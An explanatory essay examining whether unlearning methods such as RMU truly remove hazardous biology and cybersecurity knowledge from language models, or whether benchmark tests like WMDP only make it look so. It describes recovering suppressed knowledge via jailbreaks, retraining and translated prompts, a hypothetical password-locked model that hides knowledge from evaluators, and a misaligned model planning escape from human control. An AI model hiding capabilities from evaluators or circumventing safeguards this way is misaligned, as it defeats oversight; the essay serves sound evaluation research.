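# Is Hazardous Technical Knowledge Really Removable from AI Models, or Do the Tests Only Make It Look So?

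## The claim that technical knowledge is the easy case, and the doubt about it

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn from enormous collections of text. Most of what they learn is harmless, but some of it could help a person build a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid. Researchers have tried to remove the dangerous part and leave the rest. Their attempts often look successful on standard tests, because the altered model answers questions about hazardous biology barely better than chance. Other researchers argue that the knowledge is still there and that the tests fail to detect it. Technical knowledge can seem easier to remove than knowledge of how to plan, persuade or deceive, but that impression rests largely on the disputed tests.

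Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and run classifiers, separate programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a post about joint research with AE Studio, that both safeguards leave the knowledge in the model unchanged. An attacker who finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the safeguards, may therefore still reach it. Removing the knowledge would prevent this because, as Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark*, a model without it cannot help a malicious user even if the jailbreak works.

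A less capable model would also be safer, but it would be less useful. The virology that could help someone design a pathogen also helps researchers make vaccines, and understanding software flaws helps people both patch and exploit them. So the aim is to remove knowledge in a few chosen areas while keeping the model's general ability.

In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Fabien Roger gives a further motive, which is to limit what a model could do if it came to pursue goals its developers never intended. Such a model would struggle to threaten anyone with a bioweapon if it knew no biology, or to plan an escape from human control if it did not know what countermeasures people had prepared.

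### What training puts into a model

A language model is a neural network, a program that uses a long series of arithmetic steps to predict the text that follows its input. The adjustable numbers in those steps are the model's weights. A large model has billions of weights, which store what it has learned and stay fixed while people use it. The intermediate results of the steps are the model's activations, which change with each input.

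In pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Repeating this across a large part of the internet teaches the model grammar, arithmetic, French and virology together. Rathi and Radford (2026) write in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that models gain capabilities in pretraining "essentially indiscriminately". The resulting model is called a base model. Developers then fine-tune it, continuing the training on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, to make an assistant that follows some instructions and declines others.

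Removing knowledge from a model is a research problem because training does not store each fact in a separate place. The same weights are used for many subjects, so a developer who wants a model to lose what it learned about anthrax has no entry to delete.

Researchers mostly find out what a model has learned by asking it questions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets them compare different models, or one model before and after a change. On questions with four options, random guessing scores about 25%, which researchers call chance.

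Researchers also have to specify what the model should lose (the forget set), such as papers on making viruses more transmissible, and what it should keep (the retain set), such as ordinary encyclopaedia articles. In privacy cases, the forget set can be a precise list of one person's records. Nobody can list every document from which a model learned virology, so Li and colleagues use a sample and hope that the effect spreads to the whole subject. The developer also has to decide where the subject ends, which machine learning cannot settle. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how loosely the field uses the word "unlearning", ask whether a model that should forget bomb-making must lose only the step-by-step instructions or much of the relevant chemistry as well.

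### Filtering and unlearning

A developer can intervene before or after a model learns the material. Data filtering happens before. A classifier removes hazardous passages from the training text and the model trains on the rest, so it never learns the material directly.

Unlearning starts from a model that already exists and changes its weights so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, the chosen knowledge. In practice this is usually a special kind of fine-tuning with two aims that pull against each other. The method of Li and colleagues minimises the sum

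L = L_forget + α · L_retain

Here L_forget measures how far the model's activations on hazardous text are from a target that represents not knowing the subject. L_retain measures how far its activations on harmless text have drifted from those of the original model. The number α sets the weight of L_retain relative to L_forget, so raising it protects general ability but weakens the forgetting.

Filtering requires a fresh pretraining run for each set of gaps in a model's knowledge, so a developer who wants one version for a vetted biosecurity laboratory and another for the public would have to train two models, as Anthropic notes. Unlearning takes a small fraction of that effort, and people who had no say in the pretraining can apply it. Anthropic's post also describes a hybrid in which pretraining steers each hazardous subject into its own group of artificial neurons, which the developer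 can later delete. The hybrid resembles filtering in the respect that matters most for the dispute, since it acts before the knowledge has spread through the network.

### Technical and strategic knowledge

Hazardous technical knowledge consists of facts and skills, chiefly in biology, chemistry and computer security, that could help someone cause large-scale harm. One example, harmless by itself, is knowing which laboratory test measures the amount of virus in a sample. Vaccine researchers use that fact routinely, and it becomes a hazard only as part of a much longer project.

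Strategic knowledge is knowledge of people, institutions and the model's own situation that helps an agent plan, persuade, deceive or gain influence. A harmless example is the fact that developers test models before release and may read the reasoning a model writes out. Anyone who reads the news could know this, but a model that behaved well only when observed would depend on it.

Proposals for removal have covered both technical and strategic knowledge. Roger's essay lists virology and known software vulnerabilities alongside the people who run the AI company, known persuasion strategies and the steps by which a misaligned AI could become more powerful. Beren Millidge, in *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023), suggested leaving out documents about a model's own internal workings and about the methods people use to detect and neutralise misaligned AI.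 Many such documents are machine-learning papers, which are technical in the everyday sense but count as strategic knowledge because they describe the model's own situation and the people overseeing it.

Knowing how to deceive is also different from being disposed to do it. *Deep forgetting and unlearning for safely scoped LLMs* separates facts, such as the ingredients and steps for a weapon, from tendencies, such as dishonesty. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) argue that a model that affirms a user's mistake to please them often still has the right answer. Unlearning therefore has to remove the link between a context and a behaviour, which no particular sentence or document contains. Some strategic knowledge, such as the name of a company's head of security, looks just like technical knowledge, and some is closer to habit. How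 hard strategic knowledge sounds to remove depends a good deal on which kind one has in mind.

### The asymmetry claim

The asymmetry claim is that technical hazard knowledge is easier to measure and remove than strategic knowledge. Set out as an argument, it has four premises:

1. Question benchmarks measure technical hazard knowledge.
2. Interventions push the scores on those benchmarks close to chance while the model's general ability survives.
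3. A score near chance means that the knowledge is gone.
4. Nobody has shown anything comparable for strategic knowledge.

So, the argument concludes, the technical side is easier.

Most of the material for the first three premises comes from Li and colleagues. Their benchmark, WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), consists of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge, and they present unlearning as a way to lower a model's scores with little loss of its other abilities. Their claim about what a low score means is weaker than premise 3, and too weak to support the argument. They write that low-scoring models "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use", and they allow that a model might keep the knowledge and refuse to answer.

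Premise 1 also has a known limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. This is less of a problem for the asymmetry claim than it sounds, because the claim is comparative. An imperfect test of hazardous biology may still be better than any available test of the ability to gain influence.

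Tang and Khanna have applied unlearning to deception, so removal has been tried on the strategic side. But they target what a model does under certain kinds of pressure and leave the facts it knows in place. Premise 4 therefore holds only if "comparable" means something like a broad test of strategic knowledge, together with an intervention that lowers the score to chance while leaving the model's other abilities intact.

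Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not strictly follow. The demonstration may be missing because the job is hard, or because few people have attempted it. Virology has textbooks, and experts who can write questions with agreed answers, but anyone writing an equivalent test on how to win over a suspicious official would first have to decide what the right answers were. That makes the knowledge harder to test for, but it is little evidence of whether the knowledge would be easier or harder to remove from the weights.

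### The artifact objection

According to the artifact objection, premise 3 is false. A score near chance shows that a model is not producing the right answers, which can have more than one cause. The knowledge may have been erased, so that anyone who wants it back must supply it again, or it may be suppressed, meaning that it is still in the weights but does not show in the answers. If question benchmarks cannot distinguish erasure from suppression, the apparent removability of technical knowledge is an artifact of how researchers measure it.

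The objection leaves premise 1 mostly intact. Over hundreds of four-option questions, guessing will almost never produce a score far above 25%, so a high score is good evidence that a model knows something about the subject. The objection applies only to low scores. Yoon and colleagues conclude that WMDP measures the suppression of a capability, and that a model's failure to give the expected answer does not imply that the knowledge is gone. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of unlearning methods, likewise treats better benchmark scores as evidence of better suppression, but not as a guarantee of deletion.

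How much this objection weakens the claim that technical knowledge is the easy case depends on how broad the objection is. The strong version is that no method has removed any knowledge, and that every model scoring near chance still has it. The weak version is that unlearning only suppresses knowledge, while other methods, especially data filtering, may erase it.

Critics of unlearning can sound as if they hold the strong form even when their evidence supports only the weak one. The survey, for example, concludes that no existing method reliably achieves true forgetting, but it covers only unlearning methods. Rathi and Radford are explicit about the difference. They call a capability "extremely hard" to remove once it exists in a base model, and they take that as a reason to intervene during pretraining. Anthropic gave much the same reason for its work on filtering weapons information out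 of training data. The strong form is also harder to apply to filtering, because a filtered model has no hazardous knowledge to suppress unless the filter let some through or the model worked it out from neighbouring subjects.

If the strong form is right, the argument for the asymmetry claim fails, because neither technical nor strategic knowledge has been shown to be removable. The claim could still be true, but this argument would no longer support it. If only the weak form is right, a defender can repair the argument by using filtering to support premises 2 and 3. But developers can filter strategic text too, so the repaired argument would need something like the hypothesis that filtering works for facts but not for dispositions.

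The objection rests mainly on recovery tests. Researchers take a model that appears to have lost some knowledge and try to bring the knowledge back, either with specially optimised prompts or with brief further training (a relearning test). If it returns quickly, they infer that it was never removed. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, question that inference because the prompts and the extra training can themselves give the model information, in which case part of the apparent recovery is new learning. They judge that current evaluations "may both overstate and understate unlearning success".

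A commenter on Roger's essay raises the same worry with a thought experiment in which a perfect scalpel cuts everything about Harry Potter out of a model. The cut might leave a hole of exactly that shape, so that a little new training on the books would quickly restore the knowledge even though none of it had remained. Someone replying in the same thread doubts that this is reassuring, since an attacker, or a misaligned model, might exploit the hole just as easily. That seems right for security, but it changes the question from whether the knowledge is gone to how easily someone can restore it.

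Recovery tests might also wrongly indicate that knowledge has been removed. The discussion under the essay raises the possibility that developers will one day learn to make models resist retraining. An unlearning method could then produce a model that reveals the hazardous material only when the prompt contains a password. An evaluator without the password could retrain the model, find nothing and conclude that the knowledge had been erased, even though all of it was still in the weights.

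## What it means for knowledge to be removed

A model that reveals hazardous material only to people with a password still has it. Most cases are harder to judge, and some of the disagreement over whether unlearning works is about what would count as success. "Removed" can mean that the model declines to answer, that it tries to answer but fails, that its weights no longer contain the answer, or that it never learned the answer.

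### Four conditions that look alike from outside

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses the harmless example that the World Health Organization (WHO) was founded in 1948. Suppose a developer tries to remove this fact from a model, and the model then no longer gives the year when asked.

A model that fails to give the year of an event may be refusing, which means the year is in its weights but training has taught it to decline. It may instead give a wrong answer although the year is still in the weights, which is suppression. Strictly, refusal is also a form of suppression, but users can recognize a refusal, whereas a wrong guess looks like ignorance. After erasure, the weights no longer contain the year. A model that never learned the year lacks it because it was not in the training data. An erased model may still carry traces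 of having learned it, such as an odd gap where a subject used to be.

Most unlearning methods for language models target the outputs. Yoon and colleagues sort them into methods that lower the probability of particular sentences, methods that scramble the model's activations, and methods that replace one answer with another. Refusal training is a separate category, as are filters placed around the model, which leave its weights unchanged.

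*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) explains formally why a model's outputs can change without the knowledge being removed. It divides a model into a backbone, which turns the input into activations, and a decoder, which turns activations into words. A developer can change the decoder so that the outputs reveal almost nothing about sensitive content, such as the right answer to a question. But the amount of information about that content in the activations depends only on the backbone, so it stays above a fixed minimum however the decoder changes. The argument shows that methods that change only the last steps of the computation cannot erase the content, but it leaves open whether changing the backbone could.

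Some methods that seem to remove knowledge from a model instead add false or irrelevant information. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, call this obfuscation. In their example, a developer trains a model on false or irrelevant statements about Wilhelm Wattenbach, who was born in Rantzau, until they obscure the true ones. When asked for his birthplace, the model may then answer Berlin. Given Vienna, Rantzau and Berlin as options, it may still pick Rantzau, because the original association is intact. The false statements can also damage related facts. One obfuscated model placed the village of Rantzau in the state of New York.

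To tell obfuscation from unlearning, Sun and colleagues compare the model's uncertainty with that of a model trained without the fact. They measure uncertainty by entropy, H, which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one answer and highest when every answer is equally likely. Unlearning requires

H(answer | question; trained on D) ≈ H(answer | question; trained on D without the fact)

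Here D is the training data, and the left side describes the model after treatment. Obfuscation leaves the left side too low because it only moves probability from the true answer to a few decoys. Their own method trains the model to assign equal probability to every option in a multiple-choice question. The resulting model declined to answer about 93% of open questions about the people it was meant to forget.

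Sun and colleagues take those refusals as a sign of unlearning, reasoning that a well-behaved model says it has no information when it has none. Yoon and colleagues classify trained refusal as a policy that shows nothing about whether knowledge was removed. The second reading is safer here because a model can learn to output equal probabilities while its weights still contain the answer.

### Equivalence to a retrained model

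Unlearning research grew out of privacy law, under which a person can demand that a company delete their data. That origin explains its main formal standard. Exact unlearning requires a model equivalent to one that the developer retrained from scratch without the data in question. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the documents, so two runs on the same data give different weights. The requirement is therefore about probabilities. If F is the forget set, then

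distribution of Unlearn(model trained on D, F) = distribution of models trained on D without F

The usual relaxation allows a small gap. For every set S of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. Setting ε and δ to zero gives back the exact version. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier for one model than for the other. Yoon and colleagues also allow comparisons of behaviour on a set of prompts in place of comparisons of weights.

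A strength of this standard is that the best score is the one a retrained model would get, rather than the lowest possible one. If other documents contain the same facts, a retrained model will answer some questions about the forget set correctly, and so should the unlearned one. The obvious weakness is the amount of computation retraining requires. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a technique called SISA reduces the retraining by dividing the training data into parts and saving intermediate versions of the model, but its overhead is still prohibitive for large language models.

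A more basic difficulty with hazardous knowledge is deciding what to leave out. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two goals that are both called unlearning. Untraining removes the influence of the particular examples in the forget set. Unlearning, in the paper's stricter sense, removes the whole concept that those examples represent, so the right comparison is a model that never trained on any instance of it. In the paper's example, a dataset contains many circles and few stars. Untraining two circles and a star will make the model fail on the star but still recognise the circles, because many other circles remain in the dataset.

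Untraining a handful of virology papers would change very little of what a model knows about hazardous biology, since thousands of other documents teach the same subject. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that researchers often work on models whose training data they have never seen, so the forget set may contain documents the model never trained on. Their definition of unlearning works for a concept only if someone could in principle identify the training data that belongs to it. They give the ability to detect edges in images as a case where no such subset exists.

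An inspector also cannot tell from the finished weights alone whether unlearning was exact. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove that different datasets can produce the same trained model but require very different models after the same deletion. Suppose a program learns a cut-off by storing the smallest number labelled "high" in its training data. The datasets {3, 5} and {3, 9} both leave it storing 3. Deleting the 3 and retraining gives 5 for the first dataset and 9 for the second, so the stored 3 is not enough to determine the correct new cut-off.

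### Information in the weights

Deeb and Roger's standard drops the forget set and starts from a question. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The knowledge is gone if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

The symbol I stands for mutual information, the amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the WHO example, suppose the organisation was equally likely to have begun in 1948 or 1949, and the training documents reflect the true year. A developer trains a model on them and then applies the unlearning method. An observer who does not know the year starts with one bit of uncertainty, the same as for a fair coin toss, and then receives the final weights. The mutual information is zero if the weights do not improve the observer's guess at all, and one bit if they reveal the year with certainty.

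Under this definition, knowledge can still be present when a benchmark would score its removal as a complete success. A reply under *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes a hypothetical tool that replaces every fact about Harry Potter with its opposite, and notes that an attacker could recover the facts by reversing the answers. A model that always picks the wrong year from two options gets every question wrong, but its weights still contain the full bit of information needed to pick the right one.

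Deeb and Roger restrict the standard to facts that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone who knows roughly what the WHO is can rule out a founding date a million years ago, and no removal method could be expected to prevent that. But general knowledge does not help anyone choose between 1948 and 1949. The restriction also makes the standard roughly testable. Nobody can retrain a large model in two worlds, so Deeb and Roger estimate the remaining information by retraining the model on some of the removed facts and checking whether unrelated ones come back.

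### Who has to supply the content

In practice, knowledge counts as removed from a model if anyone who wants it back has to supply it themselves. An accurate summary of a virology chapter shows that the knowledge was still in the weights if the attacker's prompt contained no virology, but not if the attacker pasted the chapter into the prompt.

Many cases fall in between. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that a developer has retrained without one person's records. A user enters that person's address and demographic details, and the model combines them with what it learned about similar people to infer the person's health status. The answer comes partly from the user and partly from the model. Applying the practical standard therefore means comparing how much information the attacker put in with how much came out.

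### Three hard cases

The standards agree about a model that merely refuses, which fails all of them. They come apart on less ordinary cases.

| Case | Equivalent to retraining? | No information in the weights? | Must someone supply the content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact that follows from the retained data | Yes | No | No |
| A long text encrypted in the weights, with a short key that nobody has | No | No | Yes, given realistic computing power |
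| A fact scrambled with a random key of equal length that nobody has | No | Yes | Yes |
| A skill that outlasts the examples that taught it | Only if retraining would leave the skill too | Unclear for skills | For the examples, yes; for the skill, no |

**Deducible facts.** *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) gives the example of Ron and Ginny Weasley from the Harry Potter books. A model may lose the statement that they are siblings but keep the statements that each is a child of Arthur and Molly Weasley. The removal is perfect by the standard of exact unlearning, because a model retrained without the sibling statement would also know who their parents are. It fails by the other two standards, because the facts left in the weights still imply that Ron and Ginny are siblings, and a user can work this out by asking about their parents.

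The same thing happens with less tidy facts. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), an earlier paper with the same main title as the one on backbones and decoders, measured a model's uncertainty about whether the firm Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Place, a Toronto building. Unlearning raised the entropy from 0.411 to 1.205, which looks like forgetting, but the model stayed much surer that Oxford Properties owns a second company (entropy 0.726) and that this company owns the building (0.361). In another example, the remaining facts were that a New Jersey township borders a certain town and that the town is in Somerset County, which makes it likely but not certain that the township is too. Mutual information can measure such partial knowledge because it can take any value from zero to the full information in the answer.

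Models retrained without certain data can still reproduce knowledge contained in it. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) examined a model trained without the forget set of TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors. A considerable share of the model's answers still contained the target knowledge, including some that seemed hard to infer. The paper suggests this happened because the retained and forgotten examples resemble each other. Bogen and colleagues describe an image generator that was trained on no copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse but could still draw him, because he appeared in personal photographs in its training data.

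Suppose an unlearning method takes a long document out of a model's ordinary knowledge, stores an encrypted copy in the weights and destroys the key. This is not exact unlearning, because a retrained model would contain no such copy, though comparing the two models' behaviour might never reveal the difference. By the information standard, the document is also still there. If the text is long enough and the key short enough, only one key will produce readable text, and an observer with unlimited computing power could find it by trying them all. For everyone else, the document is gone unless they find another copy.

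With a different cipher, the information standard gives the opposite answer. The year is coded as 0 for 1948 or 1 for 1949, a fair coin toss sets a secret key to 0 or 1, and the model stores 0 if the two match and 1 if they differ. Whichever year is true, the stored digit is 0 half the time, so I(U(θ); Y) is exactly zero, and even an observer with unlimited computing power can learn nothing about the year from the digit alone. But anyone who has kept the key can recover the year at once, even though the key came from a coin toss and carries no information about the year either. Zero information in the weights therefore guarantees safety only if nothing outside the model can be combined with them to recover the fact.

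No current unlearning method is known to work this way. The case matters mainly because it shows that whether knowledge is in the weights is a separate question from whether anyone can extract it.

Yoon and colleagues consider a model whose general mathematical ability improved after it trained, without permission, on worked solutions written by another company's model. The developer then makes it unable to reproduce any of those solutions, but it still solves new problems of the same kind. The developer has not unlearned the solutions if a model retrained without them would lack that ability, but the model can keep the ability if it would have learned it from textbooks anyway.

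The information standard was built for separate facts. Deeb and Roger say that their test does not cover abilities such as coding, because it is hard to find parts of a skill that do not help a person guess the others. Roger is more hopeful in his essay, arguing that writing Python requires knowing its syntax, which a developer could in principle remove like any other set of facts. A commenter on the essay doubts that skills are like facts, citing research which suggests that networks store skills and arbitrary facts in different kinds of circuit. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* is more pessimistic. It argues that what people perceive as one ability is a by-product of structure spread across the weights, so removing the ability would mean rebuilding that structure, and there is no reason to expect this to take little compute.

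Under the practical standard, whether the knowledge has been removed depends on what the developer meant to remove. Nobody can get the worked solutions back without supplying them, but the model still has the skill, which will often be what matters to a developer worried about weapons.

### Removed from whose reach

Much of this disagreement goes away once people who claim that knowledge has been removed specify who might try to recover it. Someone who types questions into a chat window has less access than someone who can read a model's activations, who in turn has less than someone who can download the weights and retrain them. Deeb and Roger sort the existing tests along these lines. Direct questions show how often a model reveals something in ordinary use. Jailbreaks and short retraining runs show what an attacker who does not know the hidden facts could recover. Measurements of how fast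 a model relearns show how easily someone who already has the material could turn the model into a useful assistant. That last person can succeed even if the erasure was perfect, but would have to teach the model the material.

Observers also differ in what else they know, as the Weasley and coin-toss cases show, and in how much they can compute. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the last of these into the definition of information. Let V be the set of prediction methods that an observer is able to use. The usable information that X gives about Y is

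I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y) is the smallest average error, on a logarithmic scale, that any method in V can achieve without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the smallest it can achieve after seeing X. If V contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only methods for reading ordinary language, an encrypted message carries almost no usable information about its subject, and decrypting it creates some. In ordinary information theory, by contrast, no amount of processing can add information.

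If U(θ) replaces X, the encrypted document no longer looks paradoxical, because a realistic attacker can use almost none of its information while an unlimited one can use all of it. The same dependence on the attacker's abilities appears in research on erasing concepts from a model's activations. Triantafillou and colleagues note that such methods may guarantee success only against a chosen class of predictors, such as linear classifiers, which only add up weighted activations. A more flexible predictor might still find the concept.

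### Whether inaccessibility is enough

If removal is relative in this way, a developer might reasonably aim to make the knowledge unreachable by any likely attacker, whether or not it is still in the weights. This approach has an official precedent in data storage. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, which Chandramouli and Hibbard wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines sanitization as a process that makes access to the data on a storage device "infeasible for a given level of effort". One recognised technique, cryptographic erase, destroys the key and leaves the encrypted data in place.

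Deeb and Roger concede that safety "may only require making information hard enough to access", and Yoon and colleagues agree that non-disclosure is often sufficient when the aim is only to control outputs. Suppression that withstands every prompt could be enough for a company that keeps its weights private and lets people use the model through its own website, but a company that publishes its weights needs much more because strangers can retrain them.

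But inaccessibility is hard to verify. Cryptographers can estimate how much work it would take to break a cipher, because the cipher is a known procedure that they have studied for years. Nobody can make such an estimate for a suppressed fact in a neural network, so in practice the "given level of effort" is whatever the testers happened to try. Deeb and Roger note that evaluators have overestimated resistance to jailbreaks in this way, with hand-written attacks succeeding where many automated ones had failed.

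Roger thinks that tests for information in the weights are more trustworthy because retraining heavily favours the attacker. In the discussion under his essay, he writes that good resistance to retraining is "hopeless" against someone with full access and decent resources. A tester should therefore find most of what is there with modest effort, whereas finding the one prompt that works can take great ingenuity. This is a good reason to prefer the stricter target, but it depends on defences against retraining remaining weak. Deeb and Roger also acknowledge that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others, and the model would pass their test while still containing them all.

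## What a question benchmark registers

Most reports of successful removal rely on a simpler measurement than retraining a model to search for hidden knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes current evaluations as dominated by accuracy on multiple-choice questions. For hazardous knowledge, those questions usually come from WMDP. The meaning of a low WMDP score depends on details that reports rarely give alongside it.

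### The questions in WMDP

The benchmark has 3,668 questions with four options each: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Li and colleagues, a large group of academics and technical consultants, spent more than $200,000 on it. The question writers started from threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an attacker might proceed, and considered what the attacker would need to know at each step. In cybersecurity, for example, the steps run from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a machine after breaking in. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

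A public test of real weapons knowledge would help attackers, so Li and colleagues chose precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous material as proxies. Research that makes known viruses more transmissible is a precursor to developing new ones, and they expect a model that loses knowledge of the first to lose much of its knowledge of the second. They could check the proxy in biology, where experts had flagged 122 questions as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored about the same on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. That is decent evidence that the public questions cover the right subject, but it is little evidence about the format, because the private questions share it.

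The cybersecurity part differs in that many of its questions require the model to interpret program code or captured network traffic, which is closer to working through an exercise than to recalling a fact. Scores are low even before unlearning. Zephyr got 44.0%, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, got 55.3%. Since guessing earns 25%, an unlearning method has much less room to lower Zephyr's score than in biology, where it started at 63.7%.

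### How RMU lowers the score

Li and colleagues released an unlearning method along with the questions. They call it RMU, for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, and it minimises the sum L_forget + α · L_retain introduced earlier. Let M_old(t) be the original model's activations at one chosen layer when it processes token t (a word or part of a word), and M_new(t) the activations of the model under treatment. The two parts are

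L_forget = average over hazardous text of ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over harmless text of ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖²

Here ‖·‖² is squared distance, u is a fixed random direction, and c sets how far along u the target lies.

Li and colleagues took the hazardous text from biology papers and from GitHub documents on hacking, and the harmless text from Wikipedia. The method needs only a few hundred weight updates. For Zephyr, they chose layer 7, set c = 6.5 and α = 1,200, and changed weights only in that layer and the two before it.

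A toy example with two-number activations shows why this hurts the model's answers. Suppose "influenza" produces (1, 2) and "anthrax" produces (2, −1), and later layers use the difference to recall different facts. With u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 6.5, the target for both words is (3.9, 5.2). If training reached that target, the later layers would receive the same input for both words and could not use it to distinguish the diseases. A partial push also hurts the answers, since it makes the activations much larger than those layers can easily process. An earlier version of the method steered towards a direction meant to represent a novice. Li and colleagues then found that the size of the activations caused the effect, and that a random direction worked just as well.

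This procedure doesn't require deleting anything. The weights after the chosen layer, which may well store facts about influenza, are unchanged, but the question no longer reaches them in a usable form. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU, because it changes only three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Whether the facts are intact has to be tested separately.

RMU does very well by the benchmark's own measure. Zephyr's biology score fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, and the score of a larger model, Yi-34B, fell from 75.3% to 30.7%. Zephyr lost only one point on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects.

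### Four ways to score an answer

To calculate those percentages, the evaluator shows the model each question with its four options and compares the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next symbol. The letter with the highest probability counts as the model's choice, however low that probability is.

An evaluator can instead look at the probability of the correct answer's text, which avoids letters altogether. In the cloze format the model never receives the list of options. The evaluator runs it once for each candidate answer and picks the candidate with the highest average log-probability,

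score(a) = (1/n) · Σ log P(aᵢ | question, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

where a₁ to aₙ are the tokens of answer a. Dividing by n keeps long answers from losing merely because they have more tokens. The remaining method, free generation, is closest to ordinary use. The model writes whatever it writes, and a person, a program or a second model judges the result.

Suppose an evaluator asks when the World Health Organization was founded and offers A) 1919, B) 1945, C) 1948 and D) 1951. An unlearned model puts 97% of its probability on a meaningless symbol, 1.0% on C, 0.7% each on A and B, and 0.6% on D. Letter scoring counts this as correct because C is the most probable of the four letters, but free generation counts it as wrong because the model will almost certainly print the symbol. The cloze result could be right or wrong, depending on how probable "1948" is after the question without the options.

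In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested the same copy of Zephyr that Li and colleagues had treated with RMU. They used a slightly different prompt and gave credit only when the model printed an option letter. Its biology score was 14.6%, less than half of the 31.2% that Li and colleagues had reported. Guessing would practically never produce a score that low over more than a thousand questions, so the model was often not answering at all. When it did answer, it was right 39.1% of the time, which implies that it answered a little over a third of the questions. The same model therefore scores below chance, slightly above chance or moderately above chance, depending on the scoring rule.

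### Correcting for guesses

Test designers have a standard correction for guessing. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. Solving for k gives

k = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

If a model's score falls from 64.4% to 29.9% after unlearning, close to the results for Zephyr, k falls from 0.394/0.75, or about 53%, to 0.049/0.75, or about 7%. By this estimate, the method removed nearly nine-tenths of what the model knew.

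The correction for guessing can mislead because it assumes that a model without the knowledge picks at random. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. After correction, that score would imply knowledge of 28% of the answers, though someone who can't read English could achieve it.

O'Brien and colleagues then audited the whole biology set by giving three language models only the answer options. The models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. All three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 expected if each had guessed independently. They removed those 405 and called the remaining 868 the robust subset. They also used another model to find 197 questions that make no sense without visible options, such as those where one choice is "Both A and D", and removed these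 from the full set to make a cloze subset of 1,076.

The audit probably discards some evidence of real knowledge along with the shortcuts. One of the 405 questions concerns the enzyme that copies the influenza genome, and only one option correctly describes what the enzyme does. A virologist could pick that option without seeing the question. It is also the longest option, so a model could choose it because of either its knowledge or the option's length. The robust subset therefore probably understates what an untreated model knows, while the full set overstates it.

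Still, the difference is large. An ordinary model that O'Brien and colleagues trained scored 52.8% on the full set, 73.3% on the shortcut questions and 43.2% on the robust ones. A version trained on text without the hazardous biology scored 39.9%, 49.1% and 34.7%. Unfamiliarity with the format does not explain its lower scores, since extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents added only about two points on the robust subset. After the guessing correction, this filtered model would still get credit for a fifth of the answers on the full set, even though it was never trained directly on the material.

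This makes scores near 25% surprising. A model that had lost only the hazardous facts could still prefer long, careful-sounding options, so it should score nearer 40% than 25%. RMU brought Zephyr and Yi to about 31%. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and the filtered model may have picked up some relevant biology elsewhere. But the most natural explanation is that RMU also damages the model's ability to use ordinary cues whenever the text looks hazardous.

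WMDP has no retrained model to compare against, but some other benchmarks do. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) reports results on one that tests whether a model has forgotten a set of books. The original model gave the right answers an average probability of 0.594, and a model retrained without the books gave them 0.289. RMU lowered the figure to 0.002, far below the retrained model's, but the resulting model scored zero on the material it was supposed to keep. A researcher who looked only for the lowest probability would have ranked that broken model near the top.

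### Asking again, in other words

If a low score reflects a failure to answer, changing the request may bring the answers back. Doshi and Stickland tried this on Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, after applying LLMU, an older unlearning method that raises the model's error on hazardous text. The treated model scored 3.0% on WMDP's biology questions, but 37.4% when they translated the questions into Hindi. Translating the cybersecurity questions into Farsi raised its score from 1.0% to 17.8%.

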